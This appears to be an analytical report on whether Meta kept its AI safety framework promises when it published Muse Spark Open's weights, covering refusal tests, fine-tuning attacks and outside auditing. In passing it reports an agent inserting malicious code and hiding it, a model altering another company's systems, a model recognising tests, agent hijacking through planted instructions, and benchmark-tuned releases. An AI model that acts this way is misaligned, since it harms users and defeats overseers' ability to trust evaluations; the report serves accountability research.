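| Added | Consider attackers who can retrain the model when testing mitigations | Barely, since "consider" asks for so little | Researchers who retrain the published weights |
| Added | Train the model in dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of its abilities | Yes | Readers of the report, or researchers who repeat the training |

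Meta's promise on cyber misuse covers only Meta's products, so publishing weights narrows the promise without breaking it. Muse Code is plainly one of those products. A copy of Muse Spark Open that Groq runs for its own customers probably isn't, and a copy on a programmer's Mac Studios certainly isn't. Meta could ignore both copies without breaking its promise.

The first framework had no clause promising to watch for misuse. In 2025 Meta mentioned monitoring open-source models after release only as a subject for future research. The research list in version 2 has a similar item but omits the words "open source". Meta therefore first promised to watch for misuse in the same month that it released its first closed Muse model. While its leading models were open, it had made almost no promises about monitoring that it could break.

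The clause about the model lifecycle is harder to satisfy with an open release. An operational threshold is a test result at which Meta requires mitigations, such as a high score on hacking tasks. Meta could satisfy the clause for a hosted model by leaving its filters on. If it published the weights of a model above the threshold, someone would probably fine-tune the refusals out of a copy within days. The more natural reading of "throughout the model lifecycle" seems to be that the duty continues after release, though Meta could argue that it only has to supply mitigations, not make other people keep them.

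### How open weights make the release test harder

Version 2 also sets a stricter standard for release when the weights will be public. For a closed model, Meta tests its mitigations against people who can only send requests, who might disguise a question or use software to try thousands of phrasings. For an open model, it "would additionally consider" people who can continue training the model, as it would for a closed model that customers could fine-tune through its API.

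If Meta took this rule seriously, it would find it very hard to release a model that reached the high threshold. It would need mitigations that kept the risk at moderate even after an attacker had retrained the model, and current tamper-resistance methods fall far short of that. Refusal training alone could hardly be enough. Meta could instead filter the dangerous material out of the training data or keep the weights private. It could also conclude that the model didn't reach the high threshold, so whether the rule restricts a release depends heavily on that rating.

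For the hacking rating, Meta first gives the model simple challenges in which it has to break into one lightly defended machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. Meta measures pass@10, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If pass@10 stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and doesn't deploy it until harder tests are complete. These include breaking into a network of several machines with standard defenses.

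Allowing ten tries makes the first test quite sensitive. If a model has probability *p* of solving a challenge on each independent try, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%. A model that fails seven times out of eight would therefore come close to triggering the harder tests. This is reasonable for a first check, since an attacker can also try more than once.

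Meta promises to run the assessment on a fine-tuned version of any model whose weights it will publish. This rule is one of the easiest in the framework to breach, and open weights make a breach easier to detect. Meta says simple challenges could come from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. A university team could fine-tune the published weights, run the same challenges and compare scores. If the model were closed, the team could run the challenges only through Meta's filters, and Meta could close the team's account for trying.

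The biological rules are looser. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when the tester uses typical attacks to get around the safeguards. A model could give harmful answers to 60% of the requests that use these attacks and still meet this example. Meta may raise the figures for more dangerous models. It doesn't specify whether the typical attacks include fine-tuning.

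A 40% refusal rate offers more protection on a hosted model than on a downloaded one. If refusals were random, someone who made three attempts would get at least one harmful answer about 94% of the time. On Meta's servers, three attempts to get help with a pathogen might also trigger a warning and lead Meta to close the person's account. On a home computer, nobody is counting the attempts. Real refusals are less random than this, because a model that refuses one phrasing often refuses similar ones, but a person with the weights has unlimited time to find a phrasing that works.

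If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it promises to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities by training it in the relevant dangerous fields, much as OpenAI did with its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Meta sets no minimum amount of training, so a brief attempt might satisfy the promise. The preparedness report should make a brief attempt visible, because in version 2 Meta commits to describing how it drew out the model's abilities and how much time and resources it spent.

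### Who would notice a broken promise

Meta employees are best placed to notice breaches of about half the promises in the table. Meta wrote in April that it was still developing a procedure for employees to report violations of the framework. Employees could report confidentially or anonymously, and Meta would protect those who acted in good faith from retaliation. The reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee who believed that Meta had wrongly released a model would be complaining partly to the executives who had approved it.

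Outsiders can more easily check whether Meta has published documents. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the first model in the series. Meta then added a mode that coordinates several AI agents on a problem, a kind of addition that version 2 lists as a possible reason for a new report. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers that mode and concludes that the risk thresholds stayed the same. Meta has also published a report on Muse Spark 1.1, bringing the total to at least three. Anyone can confirm that these reports exist without knowing biology or hacking, but judging whether their conclusions are right is much harder.

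### Counting the promises

Twelve of the fourteen promises apply to a closed model that customers can't fine-tune. Nine apply in full to an open model, because seven of the twelve survive open release, which also adds two. By this count, Meta has somewhat fewer promises to keep for an open model.

Closed and open models differ much more in the promises that apply after release. Eight apply to a closed model: monitoring the biological safeguards, monitoring cyber misuse, improving safeguards, keeping them in place, protecting the weights, updating the preparedness report, handling incidents and updating the framework. For downloaded copies of an open model, only the promises to update the report, update the framework and handle incidents survive in full, and Meta may hear of fewer incidents.

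These numbers depend on how one divides the text. Another reader might merge the two clauses on biological safeguards, or split the preparedness report into a dozen duties because Meta lists many things each report should contain. The direction of the result would probably stay the same, because nearly all the promises that require control of the running model apply after release.

The count also weights every promise equally, though some matter far more than others. An open-weight developer that publishes its yearly update on time has kept one promise, and so has a hosted developer that spots a customer building a weapon and closes the account. Open release removes most of the promises to act while somebody is doing harm. It leaves the promises that the public can check most easily, such as publishing reports and updating the framework, so a person who follows Meta only through its publications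 might hardly notice the loss.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Its equivalent of Meta's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) introduced and whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Applying the same promises to both companies is more informative than counting each company's clauses, which would mostly favor whichever one divides its commitments more finely. If Anthropic had made the promises in the table, all eight post-release ones would apply in full to every Claude model. For Meta, all eight apply to Muse Wonder, but only three apply in full to downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open.

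A developer that hosts its model can still change its promises. Anthropic put new versions of its policy into effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. It publishes a marked-up copy with each one, so outsiders can see every change of wording, including the kinds that Meta's change log leaves out. Anthropic also has a published policy on reporting noncompliance and protecting employees who report it, which Meta was still developing in April. Such a policy may matter more than the number of clauses for promises that only staff can check.

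### Meta's other half

Meta also increasingly offers hosted products, which now include the Meta AI assistant, the Muse agent, Muse Code and the API. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) says the company's commitment to open weights has blurred over the past year. Meta offers Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version of Muse Wonder, only to Muse Code subscribers. It plans to bring Muse Wonder to Muse as well, starting with subscribers.

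Meta runs these services, so it can be expected to do everything that OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs. If it failed to monitor Muse Code for hacking, it would break the promise about its products, and it couldn't blame open weights.

In Version 2, Meta also promises to make a preliminary assessment of catastrophic risks before it tries a more capable model on a small share of its users, a stage that only hosted products have. If the model looks materially more dangerous than Meta had thought, Meta will add mitigations before going ahead.

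Promises about hosted products matter more when the product is an agent, because it acts on a person's behalf. Meta says that Muse Wonder checks in with the user before it takes important actions. Users can test this by asking it to delete some files or cancel a booking. If it stopped checking in, Meta could correct the fault for everyone at once. But Meta doesn't define which actions are important, so its statement is closer to a product description than to a promise it could breach. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), written by a Meta vice-president, explains how the agent works so that people can judge how far to trust it. Outsiders can compare this account with the product, but Meta has not necessarily promised to keep the safeguards it described in September.

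Meta could also weaken its promises about hosted models without publishing any weights. Zuckerberg has promised a private mode for Meta's agents. If that mode hides requests completely, Meta can't check them for hacking, but version 2 commits it to monitoring cyber misuse across its products. Meta might resolve the conflict by running a classifier on the user's device or by excluding its most capable models from private mode. Otherwise it would have to break or rewrite one of the two promises.

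Meta can also publish the weights of a model that it first offered only as a hosted service. On the day Muse Wonder launched, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Kitson later reported that Meta intended to keep the model closed. Meta could easily change that plan, and if it did publish the weights, five of its eight post-release promises about Muse Wonder would be much weaker for every downloaded copy.

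## How Meta moved Muse Spark from closed to open

Meta launched Muse Spark inside its Meta AI assistant in April 2026 and offered version 1.1 to outside developers through an API in July. On 15 October it published the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta had written at length about the model's dangers while it was closed, so outsiders can compare that evidence with its case for releasing the weights.

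### Why Meta rated the closed model high risk

In its preparedness report on Muse Spark, dated 28 April, Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower after them. Meta gave the high rating as a precaution. It had no proof that the model would help anyone carry out an attack, but the model's scores were too high to rule it out.

Some of the tests covered ordinary science that also has dangerous uses. In three tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Muse Spark answered between 50% and 56% of the questions correctly, which Meta says is well above the expert baseline. It scored 88% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, while experts who tried some of those questions got about 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Muse Spark on most of these tests. But a model that is good at biology will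 do well on them whether or not it would be much use to an attacker.

Meta therefore worked with a contractor, Faculty, on 44 tasks that would normally delay an attacker, from making a chemical to planning an escape. It ran them on a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not been trained to refuse. This version still refused sometimes, so Meta rewrote the model's instructions to rule out refusals. Experts supplied a marking scheme for each task, and Meta counted a model's answers as enabling if they earned at least half the available points. The table gives the share of tasks that met this threshold.

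| Tasks | Muse Spark (helpful-only) | Open-weight model A | Open-weight model B | Open-weight model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats (15 tasks) | 67% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological threats (16 tasks) | 50% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| Planning and carrying out an attack (13 tasks) | 92% | 92% | 62% | 33% |

Meta doesn't name the three comparison models, but it describes Model A as close to the best open-weight model then available. So anyone could already download a model that did roughly as well as Muse Spark, and slightly better on biology. This is probably the report's best evidence for opening the weights later.

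This evidence isn't very strong, though. The gap on biology is a single task. Model A also marked all the answers, including its own, so any preference for its own style would have raised its score. Meta withholds the names, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The tests also ran without web access or documents, and Meta expects a model with such tools to do significantly better.

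### How safeguards brought the rating down

To reduce the risk, Meta had Muse Spark and the systems around it refuse dangerous requests. It used a second set of systems to look for people who kept trying and a third to assess users' activity over long periods. Meta can look for persistent misuse only on its own servers.

Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98% of the time on BioTIER, the test of biological weapons requests that Meta uses as an example in its framework, and 99.4% of the time on a similar test about chemical agents. On BioTIER, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95%, GPT-5.4 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because Meta tested Muse Spark as a finished product, with all the protections around the model, but tested the rival models through their APIs, which leaves out any extra guardrails in those companies' apps.

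It is hard to guess how the weights would have scored alone, because the protections in Meta AI affected some results much more than others. In tests of hacking requests, they lowered the success rate of attacks only from 9.0% to 8.2%. But the model alone refused 11% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while the faster version of Meta AI refused 30%.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that refuses requests because it detects a test might refuse less often in ordinary use. Meta investigated and found that recognizing tests affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

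Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning in its April assessment, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help a skilled, well-funded group develop a new kind of biological weapon. Muse Spark had no API at the time, and Meta planned to do that assessment when a future deployment called for it.

Both omissions were reasonable for a model that people could use only through Meta's own products. They matter much more once anyone can download the weights, and Meta seems to have anticipated this. In the report, it promised to provide additional reports if it deployed the model in "substantially different contexts" or released versions with different risks.

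### From closed model to open weights

The April rating would have been a good reason to keep the weights private. PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns* attributes the decision to worries about chemical and biological misuse, but it is a machine-written summary of a single article and therefore weak evidence. Kitson reports that in October, when Meta was keeping Muse Wonder closed, its AI chief Alexandr Wang referred to security and performance. Those reasons could lead to different decisions, since better safeguards might solve a security problem, whereas a concern about performance could be commercial. Outsiders can't tell from either reason what test result would lead Meta to release the weights.

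On 10 August, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them a little more than nine weeks later. "A few weeks" is too vague for this to count as a broken promise, and the delay may have been good for safety if Meta used the time for further training or testing.

In August, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would have authority over safety criteria. Muse Spark Open was an early chance for the board to use that authority, but Meta's October announcement doesn't mention the board, so the public can't tell from it whether the directors were involved in the release.

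In the announcement, Meta bases its safety case on the extra safety training, a finding of "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and the conclusion that the model met the thresholds in Meta's framework. Meta's PyTorch team went further and called the model "a top open source choice for safety". Meta put detailed results in the model card, with the full evaluation report to follow soon. Meta doesn't say in the announcement whether any of the results came from a retrained model.

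It is unconfirmed whether the full report has appeared since. Meta's earlier reports give some idea of what "soon" might mean. Meta announced the first Muse Spark report on 8 April, but the report is dated 28 April and may be a revised edition. The report on version 1.1 is dated 9 July, around the day Meta opened the API. If the Muse Spark Open report had still not appeared by 5 December, 51 days after the release, Meta would have been much slower than with either earlier report.

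### Whether the April rules covered the release

Meta's April framework applies only to Frontier AI, and the amount of computing used in training doesn't settle whether Muse Spark Open qualified. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion for each token. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Muse Glimmer, it would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of text to reach 10²⁶ calculations.

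But a model also qualifies if it is likely to match one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. Meta had rated both the original Muse Spark and version 1.1 high before mitigations. Version 1.2 is unlikely to be less capable than both, especially since Meta promotes it for difficult coding and long tasks. Meta also evaluated Muse Spark Open under its current framework, which suggests that it considered the model covered.

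If so, a new or updated report was probably due. Version 2 lists "transitioning from a closed deployment to an open release" as an example of a change that calls for a prompt update. Meta has also written new reports for smaller changes, including one on the multi-agent mode and one on version 1.1, which covers the move to an API. Publishing the weights gives users far more freedom than either change did.

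Meta could reply that Muse Spark Open was only a minor modification of a model it had already assessed. Under version 2, a non-material modification inherits the risk threshold of the model it came from and doesn't need a new preparedness report. But the modified model must have "at least equivalent mitigations". In April those mitigations included looking for persistent misuse, which Meta can't do for downloaded copies, so it would find this condition even harder to meet than the requirement for a new report.

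A better reply is that the October framework may have replaced version 2 and changed its rules on reports. But Meta also promised in its April preparedness report to provide additional reports for substantially different deployments. That promise was about Muse Spark itself, and changing the framework doesn't obviously cancel it. Meta set no deadline there either, though, and it could argue that version 1.2 was a different model from the one it had in mind.

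### What refusal scores can show about an open model

If Muse Spark Open refused 98 out of 100 dangerous biology requests, as the closed product did in April, it would easily pass the 80% mark in Meta's example. That result would be useful for judging how the model responds to people who run it as Meta published it, including customers of a hosting provider such as Groq, who may be unable to change the weights.

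A model that originally refused 98 of the requests might refuse 50, or only 5, after someone spends an afternoon fine-tuning the refusals away, and we can't tell which from the original score. Research on removing safeguards suggests that the lower figure is more realistic.

Some attacks work without fine-tuning. In April, Meta tested whether automated attackers could get Muse Spark to break its general content rules by adapting their requests over several turns. They succeeded in 44.6% of cases, against 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta ran this test on the model without the product's other protections, so the result reflects a downloaded copy better than the BioTIER score does. But the test covered all kinds of forbidden content, and Muse Spark may have been harder to trick about biology.

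A score above Meta's 40% mark for refusals under attack would mean more if the attacks included fine-tuning and Meta reported how much training the attacker did. A model that still refuses 40% of requests after an hour of fine-tuning might refuse none after a week.

When someone can remove a model's refusals, the more important measurement is what the model can do without them. Meta measured this in April using the helpful-only version, and rated Muse Spark high risk based on tests like these. A copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed is much like that version. Its owner can also connect it to the web, which Meta's 44 tasks did not allow, or train it further on biology. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that Muse Spark Open without its refusals is also high risk, though this is an inference from the April results and Meta may have evidence against it.

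Meta may have filtered dangerous material out of the open version's training data. The open version shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights Meta was still undecided about publishing in September, as Constantin reported. Meta may have trained that base model on different text than it used for the one it assessed in April. The high rating in April was precautionary, so better tests may since have ruled out a danger that the April tests could not. The additional safety training may also be unusually hard to undo, but similar methods have a poor record, so this would need a lot of evidence.

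In Version 2, Meta promises not to deploy a model rated high for biology unless it has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. A high refusal score on the unaltered weights wouldn't meet that standard, given Meta's rule about attackers who can retrain an open model.

### Did Meta keep its promises?

The public evidence fits several answers. The table lists what would have to be true for each, assuming the April rules or similar ones were in force.

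| Reading | What would have to be true | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Meta tested a retrained model before 15 October, found the remaining risk moderate or lower, and published the evidence promptly | A model card or full report that describes the tests and when Meta ran them |
| Late disclosure | Meta did adequate tests before the release but took too long to publish them | The dates of the tests and of the report |
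| Breach | Meta skipped the required tests, or published the weights although the risk was still high | The full report, read alongside the October framework |
| Undecidable | Meta's documents leave out the retraining tests, their dates or the rules that applied | Meta's internal records, or an audit by someone with access to them |

Meta's best defense is to argue that the model card counts as an update, since version 2 does not require an update to have a particular title. Meta published detailed results in the card on the day of release. If those results include tests on a retrained model, Meta could fairly say that it had already given the public the important evidence and that the full report would only add detail. Its promise to publish "in a timely manner" would also give it some flexibility on the date.

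Meta could also argue that releasing Muse Spark Open added little risk, because Model A was already available and about as useful to an attacker. This is a reasonable argument for publishing the weights, but it doesn't help much under version 2, whose baseline excludes general-purpose AI such as Model A. The argument would be stronger if Meta changed the baseline in its October framework.

A late report would be a less serious failure than missing tests, but it would still be a failure. People began downloading the weights on 15 October, and a report published in December could not affect what they had already done. A hospital deciding in November whether to use the model would have had to decide without the report. But a late report could still show that Meta had finished the right tests before the release, which would clear it of the more serious failure.

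It does not yet seem possible to decide whether the tests were adequate. Meta has stated that the model met its thresholds, and there is no public evidence of a test result that contradicts this. But the statement is a conclusion, and the April report gives outsiders specific reasons to ask how Meta reached it. The full evaluation report could settle the question if it includes the model's rating before safeguards, its abilities after training in biology and hacking, and its refusals after an attacker has retrained it. Outsiders would also need the October framework to see which results should have stopped the release.

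A well-equipped outside laboratory could retrain Muse Spark Open and test it on public biology tests without waiting for Meta, because the PyTorch tool that Meta recommends has supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model since the day of release. Meta has good reason to keep the 44 attack tasks secret, but it could let an auditor run them on a retrained copy.

Such an audit would still be worthwhile years from now. Meta warns that its April results for the hosted product apply only to the period around launch, because it may frequently update the systems behind Meta AI. The published weights of Muse Spark Open don't change. Even if Meta took down its own copy, others would remain, such as the converted version in Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. An auditor with the original weights could test the same model that Meta approved in October 2026.

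## How much a clean record tells outsiders

Suppose Meta publishes its full report on Muse Spark Open, outside laboratories find nothing in the model that contradicts it, and nobody ever shows that Meta broke a promise about the release. Whether this clean record is a good reason to trust Meta depends on how many promises it could have broken and how likely outsiders were to notice. A simple probability model can combine these two factors, though all its numbers are invented.

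### A reliable developer and an unreliable one

Suppose every developer is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable developer breaks each breachable promise with probability *r*, and an unreliable one does so with a higher probability *u*. When either breaks a promise, outsiders find out with probability *d*.

The chance that a reliable developer breaks a particular promise and gets caught is *d* times *r*, so its record on that promise stays clean with probability 1 − *dr*. If it has *n* promises and each breach is independent of the others, its whole record stays clean with probability (1 − *dr*)ⁿ. For an unreliable developer, the probability is (1 − *du*)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives

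((1 − *dr*) / (1 − *du*))ⁿ

The likelihood ratio of a clean record is the probability that a reliable developer would have one, divided by the probability that an unreliable developer would. If the ratio is 1, a clean record is no evidence either way. If it is 3, someone who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be reliable or unreliable should, after seeing a clean record, put the chance that it is reliable at 75%.

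In the table, a reliable developer breaks 5% of its promises (*r* = 0.05) and an unreliable one breaks 30% (*u* = 0.30).

| Number of promises (*n*) | Chance of detecting a breach (*d*) | Ratio in favor of reliability | Chance that the developer is reliable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | about 10 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.8 | about 2.5 | 72% |
| 4 | 1 | about 3.4 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2 | about 1.7 | 63% |
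| 0 | any | 1 | 50% |

If outsiders catch 80% of breaches, an unreliable developer that makes ten promises has only a 6% chance of a clean record. If they catch only 20%, its chance rises to 54%, even though it still breaks three of the ten promises on average. A clean record on four promises that outsiders always check is therefore better evidence than a clean record on ten they rarely check, and it would take 24 rarely checked promises to match those four.

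A confirmed breach is strong evidence even when outsiders seldom look. An unreliable developer is six times as likely as a reliable one to break a given promise and get caught, regardless of *d*, which is the same for both. If outsiders catch one breach in five and find exactly one breach among ten promises, this multiplies the odds that the developer is unreliable by almost four. A clean record would have multiplied the odds that it is reliable by only 1.7.

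### How real promises differ from the model

In practice, breaches tend to happen together. A company that cuts its safety staff might miss a reporting deadline and skip a test in the same month. In the extreme case, a developer breaks either all ten promises or none. Outsiders then learn little more from ten promises than from one, and the ratio in the first row falls from about 10 to about 1.4.

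The model also gives every breach the same weight. Publishing a yearly update a week late counts the same as releasing an AI model that failed its biology safety tests. Someone deciding whether to trust a developer with dangerous models should care much more about the second breach, and a long record of punctual updates is weak evidence that the developer will avoid it.

Developers also choose what to promise. An unreliable developer can promise only what it expects to do anyway. If it would break one in ten of these promises instead of three in ten, the ratio in the first row drops to about 1.5. A more ambitious developer might make difficult promises, break one, and look worse than a rival that promised almost nothing.

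Finally, a developer that expects researchers to repeat its tests may run them properly for that reason alone. This effect is a large part of why checking is worthwhile, but it also makes a clean record under close scrutiny weaker evidence of how the developer behaves when nobody can check.

Publishing weights lowers *n*. By the earlier count, only three of Meta's eight post-release promises apply in full to downloaded copies of an open model. But publication might also raise *d*, because outsiders can examine the model themselves.

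### The Llama 4 that people ranked and the one they downloaded

The best-known test of this idea concerns a popularity ranking, not safety. On LMArena, a website also known as Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second.

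Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many people soon noticed a drastic difference between Maverick on LMArena and Maverick from other providers, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. Meta had disclosed in its announcement, though in a way that was easy to miss, that the ranked model was not the one it released.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, including the requests, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the ranked version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customized the model to please voters. LMArena also tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. The Decoder cautions that score differences on the site are often marginal, so a drop of 30 places exaggerates how much worse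 the released model was.

Public weights helped here, though other things did too. Users could run the released model and compare it with what they saw on LMArena, and LMArena could test the same files that everyone else had. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own API, LMArena could still have ranked it, but Meta could have changed the model after the complaints began, and nobody outside the company would have had the original.

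Because many companies ran their own copies, Meta also had a possible excuse for the model's uneven quality. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed it to hosts that had not yet set the model up properly, and denied that Meta had trained the model on test questions. Faulty setups are a real problem with new open-weight models. Researchers can rule them out by running the weights themselves, but an ordinary customer can't easily tell whether poor results come from the model or the host.

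It is less clear whether Meta broke a promise. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the ranking to models generally available to the public, which the experimental version was not. But this was LMArena's rule, and LMArena described a difference in interpretation. Meta had also disclosed that the version was "experimental". Willison (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that it was "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" of Maverick that could reach the top, and that the released version had no such tuning.

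Arena has since turned the expectation into an explicit commitment that a developer can break. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score shortly before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version.

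Developers could make the same promise about safety tests. A laboratory that tests a model before release could compute a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the developer published the weights, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the laboratory had tested the same model. This wouldn't work for a hosted model, because users never receive the file.

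### What testers have found in open models

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on them were far more susceptible to hijacking than agents built on leading US models. An attacker hijacks an agent by putting malicious instructions in material it reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's instructions.

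TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. CAISI therefore did not need DeepSeek's agreement, and its results reflect the models themselves, without any filters on DeepSeek's servers. When testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the US models.

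A later test shows how quickly outsiders can assess a model. Z.AI, which helped write the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models' safeguards did. But the model appeared to resist hijacking and trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models.

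Academic and non-profit researchers can go further and remove the safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama 3 models in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. They compared how much dangerous biological help each model gave before and after the removal, and the gap grew with the size of the model. A developer that reports only how often its model refuses therefore leaves out more if the model is large. The team has published its tools, so others can repeat the measurement on newer models.

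*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported the most recent comparison on 2 December. The tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, and open-weight models did worst. A poor result is a breach only if the developer had promised a better one, so an open-weight developer could come last in such a ranking and still have a clean record. That is a good reason to read the record and the ranking together.

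### Outsiders test closed models too

Public weights raise *d* only relative to what outsiders could have done without them, which is often a fair amount. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before that date, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

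One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

The same assessment shows why testers might still prefer to have the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests and estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks. They also tested the closed US models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. An outside tester would normally need the developer's cooperation for that, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model.

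With such cooperation, testers can find serious faults in closed models. MacCarthy describes a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then hide what it had done. But a developer that grants access can usually refuse it next time or allow only certain tests, whereas one that has published its weights can't choose who tests them.

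Even so, releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will test it. CAISI has reason to examine the most capable Chinese models, and thousands of people tried Llama 4 in its first week. But a specialized model from a small company may get no outside safety tests, so its *d* could be close to zero. Muse Spark Open should attract more attention, but its size limits how many laboratories can afford to retrain it.

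### What nobody can learn from the weights

A model's weights contain no record of the decisions made during development or of what people did with the weights afterward.

Llama 4 illustrates the first problem. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 models on LMArena in a single month before the release. They learned this by collecting about 5,800 contests from the website and recording what the anonymous models said about their identity. Someone who had only Maverick's weights could not have known that the other versions existed. Staff of Cohere, a competitor of Meta, led the study, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes parts of it, including how it counted open models.

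Private tests matter because a developer can choose to publish only the best result. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those of private versions. Safety tests have the same weakness. If a developer measured refusals 27 times with slightly different settings and reported the best figure, outsiders could repeat the test and get a lower number, but they wouldn't know whether the developer had been selective or lucky.

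Outsiders usually learn what a developer intended from people who worked there. When Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Outsiders had already worked out that the versions differed, but it took an insider to describe the choice as fudging, many months after the release.

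Rejected warnings are harder still to discover. The public knows that some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update because OpenAI disclosed them. If it hadn't, a researcher with a copy of the weights could have shown that the model flattered people, but not that OpenAI had launched it despite the testers' doubts. Similarly, the public learned from Meta that Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a test. That happened on particular computers, so it would have left no trace in a published copy of the model.

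Better documentation would help with some of these gaps, but not the missing usage records. The UK AI Security Institute recommends publishing detailed documentation alongside a model so that researchers can put their findings in context, and has written a sample checklist of questions for developers to answer. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* observes that developers' misuse tests are often opaque. Some secrecy is justified, since a full description of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the test's quality or compare it with another developer's.

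So publishing weights raises *d* for promises about a model's knowledge, refusals or capabilities, and hardly changes it for promises about how a company behaves. The invented numbers from earlier can illustrate the effect on a clean record. If a closed developer has made ten promises and the detection rate is 0.2, a clean record has a ratio of 1.7. Suppose publishing its weights makes six of the promises inapplicable but lets outsiders detect breaches of the other four at a rate of 0.8. The ratio then rises to 2.5.

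In this example, openness makes a clean record more informative even though it leaves fewer promises to break. But this result depends on what share of the closed developer's breaches outsiders can already detect. At about 35%, a clean record on its ten promises would be as informative as one on the open developer's four, and above that it would be more informative. The two records would also cover different behavior. Outsiders who learned that a developer honestly reports its models' abilities would still not know how it responds when a customer starts building a weapon.

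### Scoring a promise that doesn't apply

Anyone who scores developers on their records has to decide how to treat promises that a developer had no chance to break. They can count such a promise as kept, count it as failed, or leave it out of the total. This choice can change a developer's score by more than the difference between two companies' scores.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores sixteen companies on eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company paid outsiders to find flaws in its models. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, then the whole research team settled the rest.

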